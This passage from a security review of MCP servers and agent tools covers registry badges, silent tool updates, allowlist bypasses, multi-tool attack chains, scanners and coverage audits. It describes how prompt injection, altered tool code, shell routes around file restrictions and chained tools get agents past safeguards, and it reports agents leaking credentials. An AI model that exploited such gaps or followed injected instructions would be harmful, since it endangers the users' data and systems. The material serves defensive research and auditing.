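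The badges may never have measured this kind of safety. Directories verify servers in different ways, such as inspecting the code, confirming who owns the project and checking its popularity. Confirming the owner can expose an impostor, but it can't show that the real owner forgot to check a file path. TrendAI's comparison combines these methods, so it doesn't show whether badges based on code inspection work better than the others.

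TrendAI also sells security products, so it benefits if customers distrust free signals. It ends the article by promoting its own service for inspecting traffic between agents and MCP servers. The comparison relies on the same AI scan, whose many false alarms could hide a real difference between the groups.

Kraishan's independent study of the official registry similarly found almost no correlation between a server's popularity, measured in stars, and its number of findings. High-severity findings affected 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% overall. The rate was highest, at 18.6%, in the second-lowest tenth. About half of the servers had no stars, so the lowest few tenths were equally unpopular. Kraishan's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest tenth were visible enough to attract users but not reviewers therefore seems wrong.

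Popularity appeared to help when Kraishan compared servers of similar size and age. The odds of a high-severity finding were roughly one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, and larger servers had more findings. A user choosing between two real servers gets both effects. Together, the visible characteristics in Kraishan's model explained little of the variation between servers.

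### When an approved tool changes

A tool's author can change it after a reviewer has examined it. Kraishan measured such changes using the official registry's history up to August 2026. Of 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1% of those had changed their description, their software packages or the address of their remote service.

Kraishan calls many of these changes silent because the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Silent changes affected 40.6% of the servers with several versions. For most of these servers, the description had changed, which could mean anything from a corrected typo to a different service. A more worrying group of 370 servers kept the same name in the registry while their remote service moved to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry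 nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical user's review at installation was out of date the same day. This is too strong, because Kraishan seems to measure the time from when the author first publishes the server. Authors often correct mistakes on the first day, and most users probably install a server later.

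The registry also omits the definitions of a server's tools, which a reviewer would need most, from all 72,606 of its version records. The author of a calendar server could add a tool that runs shell commands, and the registry entry would not show it. The operator of a remote server can also change its code without publishing a new version.

Kraishan recommends recording tool definitions with each version and asking users for consent again when a server moves to another host. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. The changes probably didn't cause the flaws, and Kraishan suggests both reflect careless development. A registry could still use frequent silent changes as an easy way to decide which servers to inspect first.

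Agent frameworks may not detect changes to a tool either. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frameworks, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In each, the researchers installed a harmless tool, then updated its code so that it still did its job but also did something the user hadn't requested, such as altering an unrelated file. The tool's name, description and arguments stayed the same.

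All seven frameworks ran the new code with the permissions they had given the old code. The unwanted action succeeded in 97.6% of test tasks, and the agent completed the user's own request in 95.9%. Some frameworks asked for confirmation before each call, but this step did not check whether the code had changed.

Kan and colleagues argue that permission should apply to the exact code that someone examined. For a local tool, a framework can store a hash of the code (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code does) and require a new review if the hash no longer matches. This also blocks legitimate updates, including security fixes, until someone reviews them. The researchers tried letting small changes through automatically, but a threshold strict enough to stop all three of their harmful updates also stopped 22 of 40 legitimate ones.

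Hashes don't solve the problem for remote servers, because the user's computer never receives the code. Remote servers can also be short-lived. Padilla found that 193 of 464 public servers no longer responded as MCP servers three days later, although some may have been offline only temporarily.

### What company allowlists enforce

A company can be stricter than a public marketplace because it knows which systems its employees use, but how strict depends on the agent software. According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025), in November 2025 a company's policy could make Microsoft's VS Code block servers that were missing from the company's registry. Microsoft's Visual Studio displayed the registry but let every server run, whatever the policy setting.

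GitHub now offers two kinds of allowlist for Copilot. The older kind uses a private registry that the company hosts. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* acknowledges that this method checks only a server's name or identifier, so users can bypass it by editing configuration files. The method also can't yet strictly prevent users from installing servers outside the registry. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* still labels it a public preview and "not prioritized for development".

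GitHub recommends a newer method, generally available since August 2026, in which an administrator lists permitted and forbidden servers in a settings file that users can't override. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), a rule can identify a remote server by its web address, or a local one by the exact command and arguments that start it. Rules can also match names, but GitHub says this is a convenience and not a security control because users can rename servers. If a configuration is malformed or Copilot can't verify it, Copilot blocks the server.

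The newer allowlist is an improvement, but its coverage is still uneven. GitHub's list of programs that enforced it at launch included the Copilot app, the Copilot command-line program and VS Code, but not Visual Studio, JetBrains, Eclipse or Xcode. GitHub plans to support more programs. A company whose developers use several editors can't assume that one settings file restricts them all. An administrator can also let individual teams replace the company's allowlist with their own, so two teams using the same editor may have different protection.

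An allowlist identifies approved servers by their address or starting command. Even if the list is perfectly enforced, the code behind either can change after approval. For a local server, an administrator can reduce this risk by approving a command that specifies a version, though the package might still load newer versions of its dependencies. A web address provides no such control, because the operator can replace the service behind it.

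An allowlist of this kind also approves whole servers, so a company that approves a server for one useful tool may admit a dangerous tool with it. If the agent software supports rules for individual tools, the company can block the ones it doesn't need.

Amp, another coding agent, also uses a private registry. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, Amp blocks all MCP servers if it can't reach the registry. This prevents an outage from letting unapproved servers through, but it also blocks approved ones. Amp lets administrators apply the restriction to selected users, which is useful for a trial but leaves everyone else unrestricted.

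### The registry operators' reply

The operators of the official MCP registry leave security scanning to others. The best argument for this is that cataloguing servers and reviewing their security are separate jobs. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* explains that anyone can report a server for malicious code, spam or impersonation, and the maintainers can then block the entry and remove it from public access. Such reports can help even after a server has passed an initial check, but only if somebody notices the problem.

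Some marketplaces ask for more. Anthropic's July 2025 terms required developers of servers in its MCP directory to keep meeting its quality and security standards, and reserved Anthropic's right to remove servers. This gives Anthropic a reason to act against careless developers as well as malicious ones, but somebody still has to find the flaw.

Operators can also argue that automatic scanners are too unreliable to decide which servers to reject. Kraishan's scanner was wrong about command injection five times out of six, so a registry that rejected servers based on its warnings would mostly turn away innocent developers. Oliveira and Fiser's reviewers would have had to read about 25 of the original warnings to find each exploitable flaw, or about five after the stricter agent had filtered them. Scanners are improving, however. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) manually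 confirmed 124 of the 150 reports they sampled from a newer scanner.

The best evidence that screening can stop harmful tools comes from an experiment by Kan and colleagues. They added an AI reviewer to the seven frameworks and had it examine harmful versions of a tool before first use. It kept the tool from running in 200 of 210 test rounds. The rounds repeated a small set of tools the researchers had written themselves, so the result doesn't estimate how many harmful tools a real marketplace would catch, or show that any marketplace has removed such tools.

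The same reviewer blocked 98.3% of harmful updates when the code was readable, but only 6.7% when the researchers obscured it. Another scanner rejected all the obscured updates, including 20 legitimate ones. A registry could likewise accept only readable code, but some companies obscure their code to protect trade secrets and would have to publish elsewhere.

Kan and colleagues also ran each tool in isolation and watched what it did. This method detected all 30 harmful test cases, including the obscured ones, and flagged none of the 30 harmless ones. In a separate test, it missed an update that behaved well during the audit but misbehaved in ordinary use. In a further test with long documents, each audit took just under two minutes and cost about $0.007 in model fees. At that rate, the model fees for auditing every version in the official registry once would be about $500. The total cost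 would be much higher, because someone would have to install each server and provide the accounts it needs, and many servers run only on their operators' machines.

Leaving security checks to others is reasonable if the others do them. TrendAI's results suggest that verification by other directories has made little difference so far. The official registry's policy of removing malicious servers also addresses only a small part of what the surveys found. TrendAI classed 185 of the 4,982 issues it found as malicious behaviour, and most of the others were mistakes or poor design choices.

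## Whether one unprotected tool undoes the protection on the others

An organisation that screens, hardens or supervises its tools will probably still miss a few. How much that matters depends on what the missed tools can reach. A payroll folder, for example, is safe only if there is a check on every route to it, meaning every way an agent could read, change or send it. It is therefore more useful to count the unchecked routes to a resource than the hardened tools. The payroll folder is less safe with an agent that has 40 hardened tools and one unchecked route to it than with an agent that has two tools and no unchecked route.

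### Counting the routes

Suppose 12 tools can reach the payroll folder, and each has a working check with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 have one is:

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

Even with a 90% chance of protecting each tool correctly, developers have a 72% chance of leaving at least one route open. To raise the chance of full coverage to 90%, they would have to protect each tool correctly about 99.1% of the time. Removing routes is often easier. If only four tools could reach the folder, the chance of full coverage would be 0.9^4, or about 66%, with the same checks.

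If one of 12 tools is unprotected and the agent picks tools at random, the problem is small because the checks on the other 11 would still stop most accidents. But an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can choose the unprotected tool every time. Even without an attacker, a rule on one file tool failed to keep customer data out of a forbidden folder in *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). A rule on every tool that could write there kept the data out in all 60 runs.

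### Checks that fail together

Independence is a poor assumption when tools share code. If all 12 tools rely on one wrapper that works with probability 0.9, there is a 90% chance that every tool has a working check and a 10% chance that none does. The average number of working checks is 10.8, the same as with independent checks, but full coverage is about three times as likely. Having no working checks is also far more likely, since 12 independent developers would almost never all fail.

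Shared code has the advantage in this calculation only if every tool uses it. If two of the 12 tools bypass the wrapper and have no check of their own, as AutoGPT's RSS and Discord blocks did, the chance of full coverage is zero however good the wrapper is. A repair to shared code also helps only the tools that use it. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a flaw in MCP's TypeScript development kit reaches every project that depends on it, and that a fix to the kit can help them all.

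Writing the checks separately doesn't make them independent either. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1980s experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program then went through a million tests. The programs were very reliable individually, but several failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. AutoGPT and Flowise both look up the hostname twice, which fits that suspicion.

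Shared mistakes cause failures to cluster, so 0.28 is too low an estimate of full coverage. They also make layers of protection less valuable. When a tool's own check and the dispatcher's check each miss 10% of hostile requests, 1% get past both if the misses are independent, but the figure could be close to 10% if both developers overlooked the same trick.

### Guarded file tools beside an open shell

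The shell is the most familiar unprotected route. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 products. In 77 of them, a restriction on the built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands that could reach the same files. The reports show that users as well as security researchers run into this gap. They don't give a failure rate, because people post about agents that go wrong and 83 of the reports describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

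*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) similarly reports that Gemini, Codex and Claude enforce limits on file access separately for each tool, and that the shell bypasses them. Codex's sandbox is meant to cover both the file tools and the shell, so the result for Codex may depend on the settings.

Zhong and colleagues would attach the rules to file paths and have the filesystem enforce them, so they apply to any program that opens or changes the file. Their prototype, YoloFS, prompts the user about sensitive accesses and holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks both with and without it. With this design, nobody has to list every tool that can open the payroll folder from that machine. But it covers only files, so if the user lets the agent read a payroll record, an email tool can still send the contents to the wrong person.

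### Routes that run through several tools

Some ways around a safeguard need more than one tool. A filter that inspects shell commands, for example, gives little protection if another tool can write the files that those commands run.

The reference Git server for MCP had a flaw of this general kind. Most of its tools worked only in an existing repository, a folder whose history Git tracks. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, one tool could create a repository in any folder the server could reach, which opened that folder to the other tools. The maintainers removed the tool.

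The other tools were also less confined than they appeared. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, explains that the server never compared the requested folder with the one the user had configured. Cyata also found that an attacker could use the server to run code if the agent had a separate tool for writing files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server. Anthropic classed Cyata's first report as merely informative, and reopened it after a second report that included this combination. A reviewer who looked only at the Git server could have made the same judgement.

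### SCAN-MCP: chains within one server

Zha and colleagues built their scanner, SCAN-MCP, to find such combinations. Ordinary code analysis traces calls from one function to another, but two tools in a chain may never call each other. The agent connects them while it works, for instance by saving a file with one tool and opening it with another.

SCAN-MCP first uses a language model to find the function behind each tool, and checks the match against the source code. It then extracts that function and the local functions it calls. Next, the model identifies where untrusted data could enter each tool and which risky operations the tool performs.

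SCAN-MCP uses the model to judge, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second or make it usable. Ordinary code then searches the resulting map for chains of two to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in an operation affecting the server or the network. For each remaining candidate, the model drafts a test and predicts a visible effect. SCAN-MCP counts this as a report before anyone runs the test.

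The researchers collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP could not match about 11% of the tools to their code and left them out. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains.

To learn how many reports were real, analysts tested all 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language, in isolated virtual machines. They reproduced the predicted effect for 124 reports: 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 chains. They could not properly test some of the other 26, for example because a login was unavailable. The 19 reproduced chains were on nine servers.

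The analysts then ran the last tool in each of the 19 chains by itself, with the same starting conditions and attacker privileges. They tried several forms of input, including repeated and encoded ones, but none of the 19 effects occurred. The earlier tools were therefore necessary under the conditions tested, and a reviewer who tested only the last tool in each chain would have missed all 19 problems. An untried input might still have worked, but this control is the best evidence that the chains are more than single-tool flaws.

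The 95% confirmation rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 8,422 reported chains are dangerous, because the sample differed from the full collection. It had 0.2 chain reports per server, compared with 0.8 in the full collection. Servers with at least 50 tools account for 31% of all chain reports, but none of the 20 reports that the analysts tried came from these servers. Many reports may also describe the same fault. Grouping those with the same final tool and type of flaw reduces the chain total to 6,848.

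*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) shows that a confirmed count can be much smaller than a scanner's initial count. Its scanner examined 15,452 servers and flagged 549 groups of candidates, and reviewers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths on 87 servers. That scanner and SCAN-MCP look for different things, so the gap doesn't prove that most of SCAN-MCP's reports are false.

SCAN-MCP was also designed to check only chains of tools on the same server, so it missed any that spanned servers. It would not have found the combination of the Git server flaw that Cyata found and a separate filesystem server.

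### How the scanners compare

Zha and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same 100 servers and tested the reports in the same way.

| Scanner | Method | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | Fixed rules applied to source code | 27 of 141 | None reported | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 70 of 191 | None reported | 37% |
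| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | Compares a tool's code with its description | 0 of 2 | None reported | 0% |
| Language model alone | Reads the raw code | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Language model with code extraction and filters | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 83% |

The first three scanners examined one tool at a time, so they could not report a chain. The language model that SCAN-MCP used for its reasoning found six confirmed chains when run alone, and SCAN-MCP found those six and 13 more.

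SCAN-MCP's advantage is smaller for flaws in single tools. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, and the language model alone found 44, so a careful reviewer would run more than one scanner. SCAN-MCP's filters also discard some real chains. With the filters off, analysts confirmed 27 chains instead of 19, but they had to review 96 chain reports.

### ChainFuzzer: chains across whole applications

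*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agent applications, including AutoGPT, LangChain and OpenClaw. It looks for tools in which outside data can reach a risky operation, such as running a command or making a web request. It then works backward to find other tools that could supply the data, links them into chains, and uses a language model to discard chains that no realistic task would use. For each remaining chain, it writes a request that leads the agent through the tools and revises it until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. It then tries hostile inputs and records whether they reach the risky operation.

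The 20 applications had 998 tools. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed several tools. In Zha and colleagues' sample of MCP servers, chains made up only 19 of the 124 confirmed findings (15%). The applications averaged 50 tools each and the servers about nine, so the applications offered many more combinations. ChainFuzzer also searches specifically for chains, which probably raises the proportion of chains among its findings.

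The 365 vulnerabilities end in at most 199 tools, so some share a final tool, and one repair might fix several. The hostile input came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content, such as a web page, in 140. A user who makes an agent on their own laptop run a command may only be doing something they could do anyway, but the same behaviour in an agent hosted for many customers could expose the host.

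Both studies found effects that testing one tool at a time would miss, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how many agents are at risk. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that network rules, sandbox permissions or missing credentials can stop a chain that works elsewhere.

### When an open tool does little harm

A currency converter that contacts one fixed service, runs in its own process and cannot open files is of little use to an attacker, even if it checks nothing, because it shares no resources with the other tools. But that separation must be enforced, and a plugin that runs inside the framework's process usually has no barrier between it and the other tools.

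The converter should also not share any state with more powerful tools. Developers can give tools separate folders, databases and browser sessions, but the conversation is harder to divide because a model can copy text from one tool's result into another tool's arguments, even when the tools run on different machines.

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this copying with eight trusted MCP servers and no attacker. They planted fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents ordinary tasks such as writing a report. Depending on the model, agents copied a credential across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of the runs where they could have left it out.

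With GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0.0% to 74.4% depending on the kind of route, and the copying was concentrated in tasks that used the browser. Some pairs of tools evidently leak little when used together, while others leak often even when no tool is faulty. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and counted only exact copies, so the rates in real workplaces may differ.

An outer sandbox, such as a container without the payroll folder, can also limit the damage, but an unprotected tool can still harm anything inside the container. Zhong and colleagues counted 41 reports in which a sandbox either blocked legitimate tasks or left files inside it exposed.

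### What this means for the four views

These results give some support to using a single checkpoint, because it can apply one rule about the payroll folder to every tool it supervises. But a checkpoint that checks each call separately may approve every step of a harmful chain. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) therefore proposes rules for combinations of calls, and FORGE already tracks what each call depends on. To use such rules, someone still has to work out which tools can reach the folder.

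Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 findings, 105 of which were single-tool flaws, so checks inside each tool would prevent a lot of harm. Hardening every tool equally may still not be enough. The developer of a file-writing tool can restrict it to one folder and validate every argument, but can't know that a user will install another tool that runs files from that folder. Wu and colleagues recommend that the final tool accept only narrow inputs, such as addresses on a fixed list, and reject values that came from untrusted content. It can reject those values only if the framework supplies each value's source.

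ChainFuzzer provides an argument for protecting the riskiest tools first. Every chain it tested ended in one of 199 tools, a fifth of the total, so strong checks on those tools could in principle interrupt all of the chains. But a file writer that is fairly safe by itself becomes much riskier beside a shell, so a team has to rank its tools again whenever it installs a new one. ChainFuzzer also looked only for certain dangerous operations, so the 199 tools would not include an ordinary email tool that could leak data.

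A registry could run SCAN-MCP on each new or updated server, as Zha and colleagues suggest, and find many of the chains within that server. The registry can't review combinations of servers, because users assemble those on their own machines. A company with an allowlist can find out which servers its developers run together, and Cyata advises this kind of audit. Twenty approved servers make 190 pairs, so the company would do well to start with the servers that can reach the same files or accounts.

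## How organisations audit which tools are covered

To find tools that share a file or account, a company needs a record of every tool, the code behind it, the resources it can reach, and the safeguards on each route to those resources. The company then runs the tools to check that the record is correct. It has to repeat this work whenever a tool changes.

### Listing tools and what they reach

Auditors should list the tools from the running system, because documentation may be incomplete. AutoGPT loads every file in its blocks folder, so a tool can be in use without being documented. For MCP servers, an auditor can request the tool list from each running server. Registry entries are a poor substitute, since Padilla warns that servers in production may differ substantially from them.

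The auditor then matches each tool to its code. Software can match most tools, but not all. SCAN-MCP left some unmatched, whereas Zha and colleagues searched manually and found the relevant code for all 754 tools on their 100 sample servers. If another company runs a remote server, the auditor may have no code to read. The auditor should record that server's tools as unknown, because readers can easily mistake a blank cell for a sign that a tool is safe.

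Listing resources takes more judgement, because a tool can often reach more than its purpose requires. A document converter needs only the document it is converting, but its process may be able to open any file on the machine. An audit should therefore assume the worst case, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to do. It should also cover fallbacks. PraisonAI's crawler could open local files only when a particular library was missing, so an auditor who tested it on a machine with that library would not have discovered this access.

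An audit table should record when each safeguard runs as well as whether it exists. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines whether MCP servers check authorisation once, at startup, or on every tool call. A server that checks only at startup may later accept calls from someone it never checked, and a plain "yes" in the authorisation column would not show this.

### A small coverage matrix

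Suppose an agent has six tools, and the company wants to protect its internal network and its payroll folder.

| Tool | Can reach internal network | Address check | Can reach payroll folder | Folder check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page reader | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Feed reader | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Document importer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email sender | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
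| File editor | No | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Calculator | No | Not needed | No | Not needed |

Three of the four tools that can open network connections check the address first. An attacker who controls the agent can still reach the internal network through the fourth, the email sender. The payroll folder is better protected, because all three tools that can reach it have a check.

The percentage also depends on what the auditor counts. Three of the six tools have an address check, which gives 50%, but five have no gap in their network protection, which gives 83%. The email sender is equally exposed whichever figure a manager reports. A list naming the unchecked routes to each resource is more useful than a percentage.

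An audit with one row per tool may miss gaps within a tool. Suppose the document importer checks the address it receives but not the address of a redirect, a flaw that LangChain's text splitter had. The three web tools have two routes each, direct and redirected, and the email sender has one. Five of these seven routes have a check. Repairing only the email sender would raise the company's tool coverage to 100% but leave the importer's redirects unchecked.

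A firewall that blocks internal addresses for the whole agent process would cover all seven routes, provided all four tools run inside that process. The matrix also needs to record what each tool can write and which other tools might open or run that output. Otherwise it will miss the chains that SCAN-MCP and ChainFuzzer found.

### Testing the marks

Configuration files don't always show which safeguards are in place. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran a scanner on the configurations of ten remote servers, and the scanner reported that seven had no authentication. Four of those were open, but the other three required a login that their configurations didn't mention. Such false alarms only waste time, but it is dangerous when documentation describes a safeguard that doesn't exist. A code comment in PraisonAI's guard, for example, described a hostname check that was missing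 from the code.

The company can test file tools with made-up data. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a system that screens the code of MCP servers, then runs them on controlled installations containing synthetic files and resets everything between cases. An auditor could similarly put a harmless file outside a tool's permitted folder and check whether the tool returns it.

Auditors should judge each test by what happened on the machine, because a model may write a refusal after the tool has already run. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) expresses security goals as automatic checks on the recorded messages and the final state of the system, such as whether sensitive content reached a destination the attacker controls.

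A test can also fail to find a problem because the test itself is broken. If the test machine has no network connection, for example, every address check will appear to work. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, deals with this by pairing each forbidden action with a permitted one that uses the same route. There are three possible verdicts:

- If the permitted action fails, the test is inconclusive.
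- If the permitted action works and the forbidden one has an effect, the safeguard has failed.
- If the permitted action works and the forbidden one has no effect, the tester records that they observed no violation.

The third verdict applies only to the version, settings and inputs tested. For the email sender, the permitted action might be connecting to an approved test mail server, and the forbidden action might be connecting to a harmless internal server that the company set up for the test. Garware also introduced twelve faults into the test setup, such as results left over from an earlier run, and none led to a false all-clear.

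Garware used this method on PraisonAI's tool loading. PraisonAI could load and run tools from a local Python file, and after a security report its developers required the operator to switch this feature on. They added the restriction in two places but missed a third, where templates can override the usual tools. When Garware repeated the originally reported test on version 4.6.31, PraisonAI appeared to be fixed, but a test of the third route still ran Garware's harmless code. Version 4.6.32 fixed that flaw, which has its own CVE number.

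An auditor who repeated only the original test would therefore have marked tool loading as protected one release too early. Garware called the loading functions directly, so the result shows that the restriction was missing but not that an outsider could have exploited it. It is also a single case, since Garware's other five tests, on Langroid, Agno and CrewAI, compared versions before and after a fix and did not test a second route.

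Published version numbers are also an unreliable guide to which releases are fixed. Garware found that PraisonAI's first restriction appeared one release later than the advisory information indicated. For a flaw in CrewAI's file writer, outside databases implied that every release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe, but version 1.11.0 still wrote files outside the permitted folder, while version 1.11.1 blocked such writes. An auditor should therefore test the version the company runs.

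### Comparing similar tools

An auditor who doesn't know which checks a tool should have can compare it with other tools that do the same job. If nearly all of them check an address before connecting, a tool that doesn't is suspect.

In 2001, Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, turned this idea into a way of finding errors in operating systems. Their software inferred rules from the code itself, so nobody had to write the rules down first. One of its templates was "Does security check Y protect X?", where X is an operation. The software counted how often the code performed X and how often it ran Y beforehand, then ranked the exceptions with this formula:

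z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here *n* is the number of times the operation appears, *e* is the number of times the check comes first, and *p₀* is an assumed rate, usually 0.9. A high score means the rule is probably real and an exception is probably a mistake. The score is about 10.4 if 999 of 1,000 operations have the check, 1.6 if 39 of 40 do, and −1.0 if three of four do, as with the network tools in the matrix.

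The formula would therefore rank the email sender as a weak suspect, because four tools are too few to establish a pattern. But a company with four network tools doesn't need statistics, because somebody can read the code of each exception. Engler and colleagues also describe a method for small numbers. If two functions implement the same interface and one checks an argument that the other uses unchecked, the two programmers had contradictory beliefs, and at least one was wrong. The mistake could be an unnecessary check rather than a missing one, but a person can usually tell quickly. The researchers found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD using both methods.

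Shao, Ott and colleagues adapted the comparison to Android in *Kratos* (2016), using a tool of the same name. It traces the different routes an app can take to the same sensitive function and compares the security checks on each. Android 4.4 had two routes for changing Wi-Fi settings. One required three permissions, including one that only system software can hold. The other required only two, both available to ordinary apps, which let an ordinary app make a change that the first route would have blocked.

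Shao and colleagues found such inconsistencies in all six versions of Android they examined and identified 14 exploitable vulnerabilities. The Android team had responded about 11 of them and confirmed them all, but rated them low severity. Some developers were evidently unsure what to protect, since two unprotected functions in one file each contain the comment "Do we need a permissions check here?"

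Language models have made it easier to recognise code that does a similar job. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on 35 C and C++ projects, that uses a model to identify sensitive operations and the conditions each one needs. The system then discards a warning if many similar operations in the project lack the same condition. This removed about 25% of the false alarms and none of the true findings. With its best-performing model, the system explained 20 of the 35 known flaws.

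Comparing tools with each other won't reveal a check that all of them lack. Flowise left its deny list empty by default, so on a new installation its tools would all have seemed consistent. A common mistake can also look like the standard. If most tools look up a hostname twice, as the AutoGPT and Flowise wrappers did, a tool that does it correctly looks like the exception.

Some advisories on agent tools contain comparisons of this kind. According to Garware, the advisory on PraisonAI's third loading route describes that route as equivalent to the two places the developers had already restricted. The advisory on PraisonAI's web guard points to a file tool that already had the missing check. An auditor can make such comparisons by sorting the matrix by resource and reading the tools in each group side by side.

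### How far to trust a scanner

Many companies would rather run a scanner than read code. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built one for agent software, described in *AGENT AUDIT* (2026). The scanner recognises 12 ways that Python frameworks mark a function as a tool, and checks whether the tool's arguments can reach a dangerous operation. It also searches for exposed passwords and keys, and reads the configuration files that connect agents to MCP servers.

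Agent Audit's developers tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten and raised no false alarms.

The comparison probably makes Agent Audit look better than it is, because the same team built the scanner and the benchmark. Of the 42 flaws, 22 involved credentials or MCP configuration, which general scanners mostly don't look for. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it could have trouble with a tool that relies on a wrapper, where the check and the request are in different functions. It analyses JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns.

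Agent Audit's rules cover all ten categories in the agentic Top 10 from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The categories include tool misuse, identity and privilege management, and supply-chain risks. They are a useful reminder of what to look for, but a scanner with rules for all ten may still not show which of a company's tools have an address check.

Results on larger collections are much worse. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, assembled 64,611 distinct MCP servers and prepared more than 37,000 of them for live testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct. A warning that applies to nearly every server is also little help in deciding which to inspect first.

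Chen and colleagues also found that scanners were inconsistent with one another. Such disagreements can be large. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners covered 61,990 listings for skills, the packages of instructions that OpenClaw users install. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed about 23,702 (38% of the total).

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Of the 35,600 skills with a warning from at least one of three scanners, 81.9% had a warning from only one. No pair of scanners had a Cohen's kappa above 0.082, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

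Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry classified as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. But SkillSpector raised warnings about 75.3% of the skills in the registry's less serious "suspicious" category. Similarly, *MCP-38* (2026) compared five MCP security tools with a list of 38 kinds of threat and found that together they covered at most 18.

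Other disagreements come from crude rules. In Cankurt's audit of 33 local MCP servers, a pattern-matching scanner raised 27 warnings, of which Cankurt judged six genuine concerns. All eight warnings about prompt injection were false alarms, mostly triggered by ordinary instructions about which tool the model should call first. Cankurt's count is a little uncertain because the article treats one warning about a database tool as a false alarm in one place and a genuine concern in another.

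A company can still use scanners to find tools and risky operations to list in the matrix, and running several will find more candidates. But a clean result should not count as a mark in the matrix, because the scanner may not test for that check. Vendors' coverage statements, such as GitHub's list of what Copilot's firewall leaves out, are a better starting point for the products they describe, and the company can test those statements too.

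### Keeping gaps from returning

The matrix starts to go out of date when somebody adds a tool. A lint rule that forbids ordinary web clients, like the one suggested for Flowise, can catch code that bypasses the wrapper before anyone merges it. Such a rule takes little effort because it only has to match library names, but it misses any library not on its list.

A lint rule also can't determine whether the wrapper's check is adequate. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) examined 50 recent flaws in ordinary software and concluded that no general pattern could describe 21 of them (42%). These flaws depended, for example, on an application's own permission policy or on whether an existing check was good enough. Another seven fitted a pattern only if somebody first marked the relevant inputs or operations.

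Rules based on past flaws can catch new ones of the same kind. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, wrote static-analysis rules for agents such as OpenClaw and tested them on flaws they had not used when writing the rules. The results were within four percentage points of those for the flaws they had used.

A shared test suite can check behaviour that a lint rule can't. Every tool that opens connections would have to pass the same tests for internal addresses and redirects, whoever wrote it and whichever library it uses. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) offers a model for testing permissions, with eight security rules for systems like MCP and paired legitimate and illegitimate cases to test them. The legitimate cases catch checks that are too strict, such as a server that checks only who owns a file and so refuses a colleague to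 whom the owner has properly delegated access. The researchers also removed protections from copies of the code to see what each one contributed. A company can do the same to its own wrapper to confirm that the tests fail when the address check is missing.

The test suite should get its list of tools from the framework and fail if any tool has no entry in the matrix. If tool authors have to add their own tools to the suite, an author who forgets the wrapper may well forget the tests too.

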